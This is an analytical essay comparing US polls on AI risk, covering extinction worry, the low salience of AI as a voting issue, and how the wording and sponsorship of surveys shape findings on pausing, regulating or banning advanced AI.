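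These repeated questions are also the best guide to change over time. The share choosing AI from YouGov's list barely changed, from about 17 per cent in 2023 to 16 per cent in August 2025. Answers to the direct question varied more. Concern was at 46 per cent in April 2023, 36 per cent in a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June. Fear of extinction from AI was thus no more common in mid-2025 than in the weeks after the open letter, even though other views of AI were becoming gloomier. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025.

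In a later survey, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41 per cent said they were. Perhaps they were thinking of AI, or perhaps about four in ten people will say they are concerned about almost any modern cause of human extinction.

An extreme statement can make the public look less worried than it is. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 22 per cent agreed that "if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die", 50 per cent disagreed and 28 per cent were not sure. The statement was adapted from a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. YouGov took the result to mean that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. But disagreeing only means rejecting the claim that death is certain, so someone who puts the chance at one in three ought to disagree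 too.

### Salience

None of the results above measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when no pollster has raised it. A respondent can sincerely say that AI might end the human race and then not think about the subject again for a year.

Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21 per cent worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot or more. Worry was more closely linked to a general expectation that AI would do harm than to a belief that it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities noted that it had no comparable figures for other issues, and people may worry just as little about nuclear war.

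Comparing AI with other political issues deals with that problem. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the US magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The 25 per cent in the title are the voters who expected extinction and left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong for them, since a voter worried about prices and health care has already used both choices. Still, more than nine in ten of the people who think AI will probably end humanity find two other issues more pressing, so many of them probably hold the belief rather loosely.

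Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. If so, today's percentages are less reliable as a forecast, because voters who have thought little about AI can easily change their minds about it, in either direction.

### GovAI's criticism, and a reply

The fullest criticism of this kind of polling comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys of the public, mainly from the US and the UK. It finds that pollsters seldom use the same measures, that few have tested whether their questions measure what they are meant to, and that the US had no long-running survey of attitudes to AI. Sampling is often poor as well. Of 112 studies in a database the review draws on, 43 per cent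 used online samples without quotas or weighting, and only 18 per cent used random samples of the population.

In their review, Dreksler and colleagues share Rethink Priorities' doubts about what questions on concern measure. They warn that measuring concern about AI separately from other concerns may lead to overly strong conclusions, because AI tends to rank low when people compare it with other global risks, though they add that the evidence for this is limited and dated. They also caution that the arguments for and against each policy in AIPI's 2023 surveys with YouGov could have affected support, depending on how appealing each argument was, and they advise readers to look at the questions before drawing conclusions.

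Their most serious objection is that surveys seldom tell people what a policy would cost or whether it is feasible. Researchers have also rarely asked how important people consider AI policy compared with other political issues, so respondents can support a slowdown without giving up anything.

Support for caution has survived most of the rewordings tried so far. More people favoured a pause than opposed it in YouGov's three versions and in Rethink Priorities' more neutral one. More people chose slower than faster, or "too fast" than "too slow", whether or not the pollster gave arguments, a middle option or a "don't know" option. AIPI got such results, but so did organisations with no stake in a slowdown. If one sponsor's careful phrasing had created the majority, it should have disappeared in some of these other polls.

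This answers the charge of slanted wording well, but it answers the point about costs less well, because almost none of the rewordings included any costs. Two came close. Verasight's respondents read that faster development would make people's lives better and the economy richer, and support for slowing down was below half. YouGov's third group read that a pause would threaten enormous benefits, and support stayed at 60 per cent. That warning may have made so little difference because a six-month pause is a small and temporary sacrifice. Neither pollster, nor AIPI in the poll it gave to TIME, asked people to accept a definite loss, such as a later cure for a disease or a lead for China.

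### Direction and size

In all the polls compared here, people who took the cautious side on the pace of AI development outnumbered those on the other side, from about two to one in Verasight's poll to more than thirty to one in the 2026 polls. The cautious share ranged from 47 to 83 per cent, so a writer who wants to report a majority, or to avoid reporting one, can find a respectable poll to cite. Support for a pause varied less, from 51 to 69 per cent, probably because the polls all asked about the same concrete proposal.

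The most dependable finding on extinction is that nuclear war came well ahead of AI in every format that compared the two. No single percentage captures the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI, so a figure is only useful together with its question. The low salience of AI also looks solid, since two quite different questions, asked three years apart, both support it.

Some results even reverse between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm, while 41 per cent expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used a finer scale of answers and estimated that 48 per cent expected more good and 31 per cent more harm. Rethink Priorities couldn't identify the cause of the difference, but suggested that Monmouth's description might have made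 people imagine something hostile.

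## Do polls by other sponsors find the same?

Universities, news organisations and a pollster whose work a pro-innovation think tank publishes have also found broad support for government rules on AI. Their findings vary more on how far the two parties differ and on whether the public would rather ban AI than leave it unregulated. One poll found no majority for caution when that meant accepting that China might take the lead.

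### The objection to sponsored polls

An advocacy group that pays for a poll decides what to ask, which answers to offer, and which results to announce. It can mislead at each step without altering any responses, even if the sample is good.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has been open about wanting to change policy. In its 2024 release *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, it wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It also wrote of channelling Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI now describes itself on its website as an independent research organisation and says that Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies.

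In a funding appeal, the AI Policy Institute said it takes its poll results directly to senior policymakers in both parties. It put its base budget for 2026 at $3.87 million, with about a quarter for polling, research and events. It also reported receiving about $2.3 million over the previous 12 months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's long-term survival. The two grants it lists from the fund total $1.635 million, so the larger figure may include other donations.

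A poll showing that the public was not worried about AI risk would be of little use to AIPI or its donors, though none of this makes AIPI's numbers wrong.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), one of the bluntest attacks on an AI poll, concerns a different sponsor. It comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours faster adoption of new technology, and criticises a Blue Rose Research poll that tested messages for Democrats. ITIF objected that the poll made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, and used emotive language before measuring opinions. It also accused Blue Rose of leading with the 69 per cent who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, while burying a nearly even split between optimists (44 per cent) and pessimists (41 per cent).

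The complaint about false choices applies equally to the AIPI question that TIME reported, because its two options were compatible. The complaint about selective headlines is harder to make against AIPI's recent polls, because AIPI publishes the full toplines, including the results it left out of its announcements.

### Rival polls on a California bill

In the summer of 2024, groups on both sides polled Californians about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The results varied greatly, and each sponsor's results favored its own position.

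The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned a poll of 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. Respondents had just read that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. They read no argument for the bill. In the previous question, they had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state.

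Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, so nearly every small startup would be exempt. Lovely also found that the Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the questions.

AIPI ran three polls on the bill that summer and found 59, 65 and then 70 per cent in favour. In the July poll, the AI Policy Institute (2024) gave both sides' arguments, including opponents' claims that the bill would create red tape and drive companies out of California. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that AIPI's question was "much fairer" than the Chamber's. The highest figure, 77 per cent, came from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill.

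After criticism of the earlier polls, AIPI's Colson wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who is sceptical of regulating AI. Of the 1,018 likely voters who answered it in September, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. The lead was smaller, with 48 per cent in support and 33 per cent opposed, when the question named prominent people on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it.

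This result is some of the best evidence that AIPI's phrasing didn't create its majorities. Ball had strong reason to remove slanted wording, yet support stayed within the range of AIPI's own three polls. But the main question left out the economic costs the Chamber had relied on. The argument it included against the bill was that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, and voters may care less about that than about jobs.

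### Has the government done too little?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no campaign on AI, asked a plainly worded question about regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports the results from 1,330 adult citizens, whom the research company SSRS surveyed from 17 February to 20 March 2026. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. AIPI found a larger majority with a similar question in late 2023, when the figures were 75, 18 and 6 per cent. In the Annenberg survey, 43 per cent of the people who expected AI to have a very positive impact also said "too little".

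The parties were further apart than in AIPI's polls. Seventy-seven per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans said "too little". AIPI described partisan differences in its June 2026 survey as "negligible", with 64 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans supporting a formal safety review for advanced models.

Both results can be right. With a Republican in the White House, people asked what "the government" has done are partly judging President Trump, while people asked about safety reviews are mostly judging companies. The AI Policy Institute reported another poll that fits this explanation. Three-quarters of likely voters supported a voluntary safety pledge that Trump and six AI companies had signed, including 88 per cent of Republicans and 60 per cent of Democrats. Bipartisan agreement on an AI policy may therefore end once voters associate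 the policy with a politician.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation made more effort than any of these pollsters to present the case against regulation. It surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, soon after the White House released an AI plan that opposed regulation. According to the questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents first read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers. They then read a proposal that any AI program making important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or medical cover, should have to pass a government-approved test before use. They rated how convincing they found each of ten alternating arguments, five for the proposal and five against, before giving their verdict on it.

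Seventy-nine per cent favoured the proposal, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats, and 20 per cent opposed it. Majorities of 59 to 69 per cent found each argument against testing convincing, while 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. The most persuasive opposing argument was that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests. Sixty per cent found it convincing that companies would pass their costs on to consumers and that people could lose many of AI's benefits, so many respondents must have accepted that testing has drawbacks and supported it anyway.

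*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that experts from each side reviewed the programme's material for accuracy and balance, but the balance wasn't perfect. The description compared the proposal to testing new drugs, which is flattering, and the supporting arguments included real cases of people wrongly accused of fraud or denied treatment, while the opposing arguments were mostly general. The sample also came from opt-in panels, including Cint, which supplied AIPI's June 2026 respondents. The proposal dealt with bias, privacy and errors in AI that banks and hospitals use, so the results are only indirect evidence of opinion on the catastrophic risks that concern AIPI.

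### Caution when it has a price

Fox News used a better sampling method than AIPI, drawing 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file in December 2025. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 80 per cent favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the US, while 20 per cent preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AIPI poll reported in TIME, 75 per cent of each party favoured caution, but the question did not give competition with China as a reason for speed. Support for caution was no lower in the Fox poll, which did give that reason.

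When Fox asked voters who should regulate AI, 61 per cent chose some part of government (26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president) and 28 per cent chose the technology industry. Fox presented voters as divided, but the result is close to that of AIPI's June 2026 survey, in which 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent company-led ones. Most voters in both polls wanted public officials in charge, though those in the Fox poll were split over which officials.

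In the Fox question, nobody had to give anything up for the sake of caution. Two other polls included a price:

| Poll | Price of caution | Price of speed | Careful (%) | Fast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | none stated | none stated | 80 | 20 |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | delayed breakthroughs | mistakes along the way | 77 | 23 |
| Public First, 2024 | China or others may take the lead | none stated | 35 | 43 |

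The Axios Harris result, from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), suggests that people will readily wait longer for new technology if companies "get it right the first time". But they are less willing to wait if China might move ahead. The polling company Public First asked whether the US should stay at the technological frontier or develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slower progress and China or another country moving ahead. More respondents chose staying at the frontier, and about a fifth chose neither.

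AIPI's question in TIME did not ask voters to accept that definite loss, and including it removed the cautious majority. But the Public First question is slanted the other way. It mentioned a serious harm from caution and none from speed, much as AIPI had mentioned terrorists in only one of its options. A fair version would tell people what they might lose either way, and would probably give a result somewhere between the two.

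This sponsor's sympathies are also clear. Daniel Castro, director of ITIF's affiliate the Center for Data Innovation, complained in his foreword to the 2024 report that the media vilify AI, and he hoped that public support would grow. Yet most of the results in Dupont, Ali, Price and colleagues (2024), *What does the public think about AI?* (a title it shares with GovAI's review), would suit AIPI. Sixty-four per cent wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm, and 60 per cent wanted them to disclose details of their models and safety tests. A ban on exporting advanced AI to hostile governments had 64 per cent support, the same share that AIPI found for the export ban in its own poll that May. Respondents could have answered that a policy wasn't necessary yet, so these majorities wanted action now.

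Public First repeated the poll in 2025, and ITIF published the results. The summary describes more qualified support than before. Americans supported many AI policies "in the abstract" but were less keen to introduce specific ones now, and they were torn over whether slowing AI would be worthwhile if China took the lead. However, Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group focused on US competitiveness, found that Americans favour both US progress in AI and rules for its safety, so most people apparently don't see these as alternatives unless pollsters make them choose.

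### A ban or no regulation

Polls by different sponsors differ most when they offer only the two extremes, a ban on AI development or no regulation. In January 2025 AIPI surveyed 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Forty-eight per cent chose a ban, 18 per cent chose no regulation and 34 per cent were unsure. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* had a subheading that the public "would rather ban AI development than have no regulation at all". The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, found 30 per cent for a ban, 34 per cent for no regulation and 36 per cent unsure.

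The ban in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* was mild. It would have left ChatGPT available and outlawed only systems larger than those already in existence, and only "for the time being", until research showed that more powerful ones would be safe. The alternative held users responsible for all illegal uses of AI and producers for none, wording that makes a free market sound unattractive. Transformer's summary, that people would halt AI development "entirely", omits the conditions that made the ban easy to accept.

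Support for a ban on AI in general would almost certainly be lower, and many of Searchlight's respondents may have thought they were being asked about such a ban. When Dupont and colleagues asked about banning new research into AI, 22 per cent wanted a ban now and 35 per cent called it a bad idea. Transformer's subheading is therefore too broad, but a ban was few people's first choice in AIPI's own poll, where 58 per cent preferred safety mandates and 20 per cent preferred the ban.

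AIPI asked people to choose between a ban and no regulation again in June 2026, with nearly the same wording. Support for a ban rose to 63 per cent while support for no regulation stayed almost level at 17 per cent, so the change came mostly from a fall in the share who were unsure. That may be partly because the later poll covered likely voters, who tend to have firmer opinions.

### AIPI's answer to its critics

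*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on the June survey of 1,007 likely voters, only partly answers the criticism about wording. AIPI wrote that most policy questions set each option against its strongest objection, and that support for federal oversight stayed between 59 and 78 per cent across eight framings.

The highest figure comes from a question that included no objection to regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 78 per cent of voters chose "regulatory guardrails" that would, among other things, stop people from using AI to make bioweapons, while 8 per cent chose no regulation. The question didn't mention cost, delay or China. The question on whether safety reviews should be required or voluntary also included no objection, and 65 per cent chose required reviews.

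AIPI included opposing arguments in other questions, and those results are more convincing. After reading that government testing of advanced models could slow American AI and give officials too much influence over private companies, 59 per cent supported it and 23 per cent opposed it. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71 per cent support, despite a similar warning. Support was lowest, at 55 per cent, for working with other countries on shared safety standards, which Republicans backed by only 49 to 33 per cent. The objections to that proposal included China carrying on without restrictions and foreign influence over US companies, so the lower support can't all be due to the China argument, but the result fits what Public First found.

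The 86 per cent who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems agreed with a one-sentence statement that gave no reason to disagree. The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which the AIMS survey showed, probably raised that figure.

The eight framings may also be a weaker test than they appear. AIPI wrote that it used split-sample experiments, like the one YouGov ran on the six-month pause. But its toplines give separate group sizes for two questions that only some respondents answered, and none for the eight framings. If the same people answered all eight, many would have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

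Question order also matters when comparing polls over time. AIPI opened its January 2025 poll by asking whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, and 50 per cent were more concerned. In June 2026 it asked this after more than a dozen questions about AI policy, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and 56 per cent were more concerned. The earlier questions could account for some of that increase.

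AIPI's other defence is a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. That is reassuring about its samples but can't show that the questions were fair, because both polls used the same ones. AIPI wrote and reviewed the June questionnaire internally, and a critic could reasonably ask why it didn't bring in an opponent of regulation, as it did with Ball in 2024.
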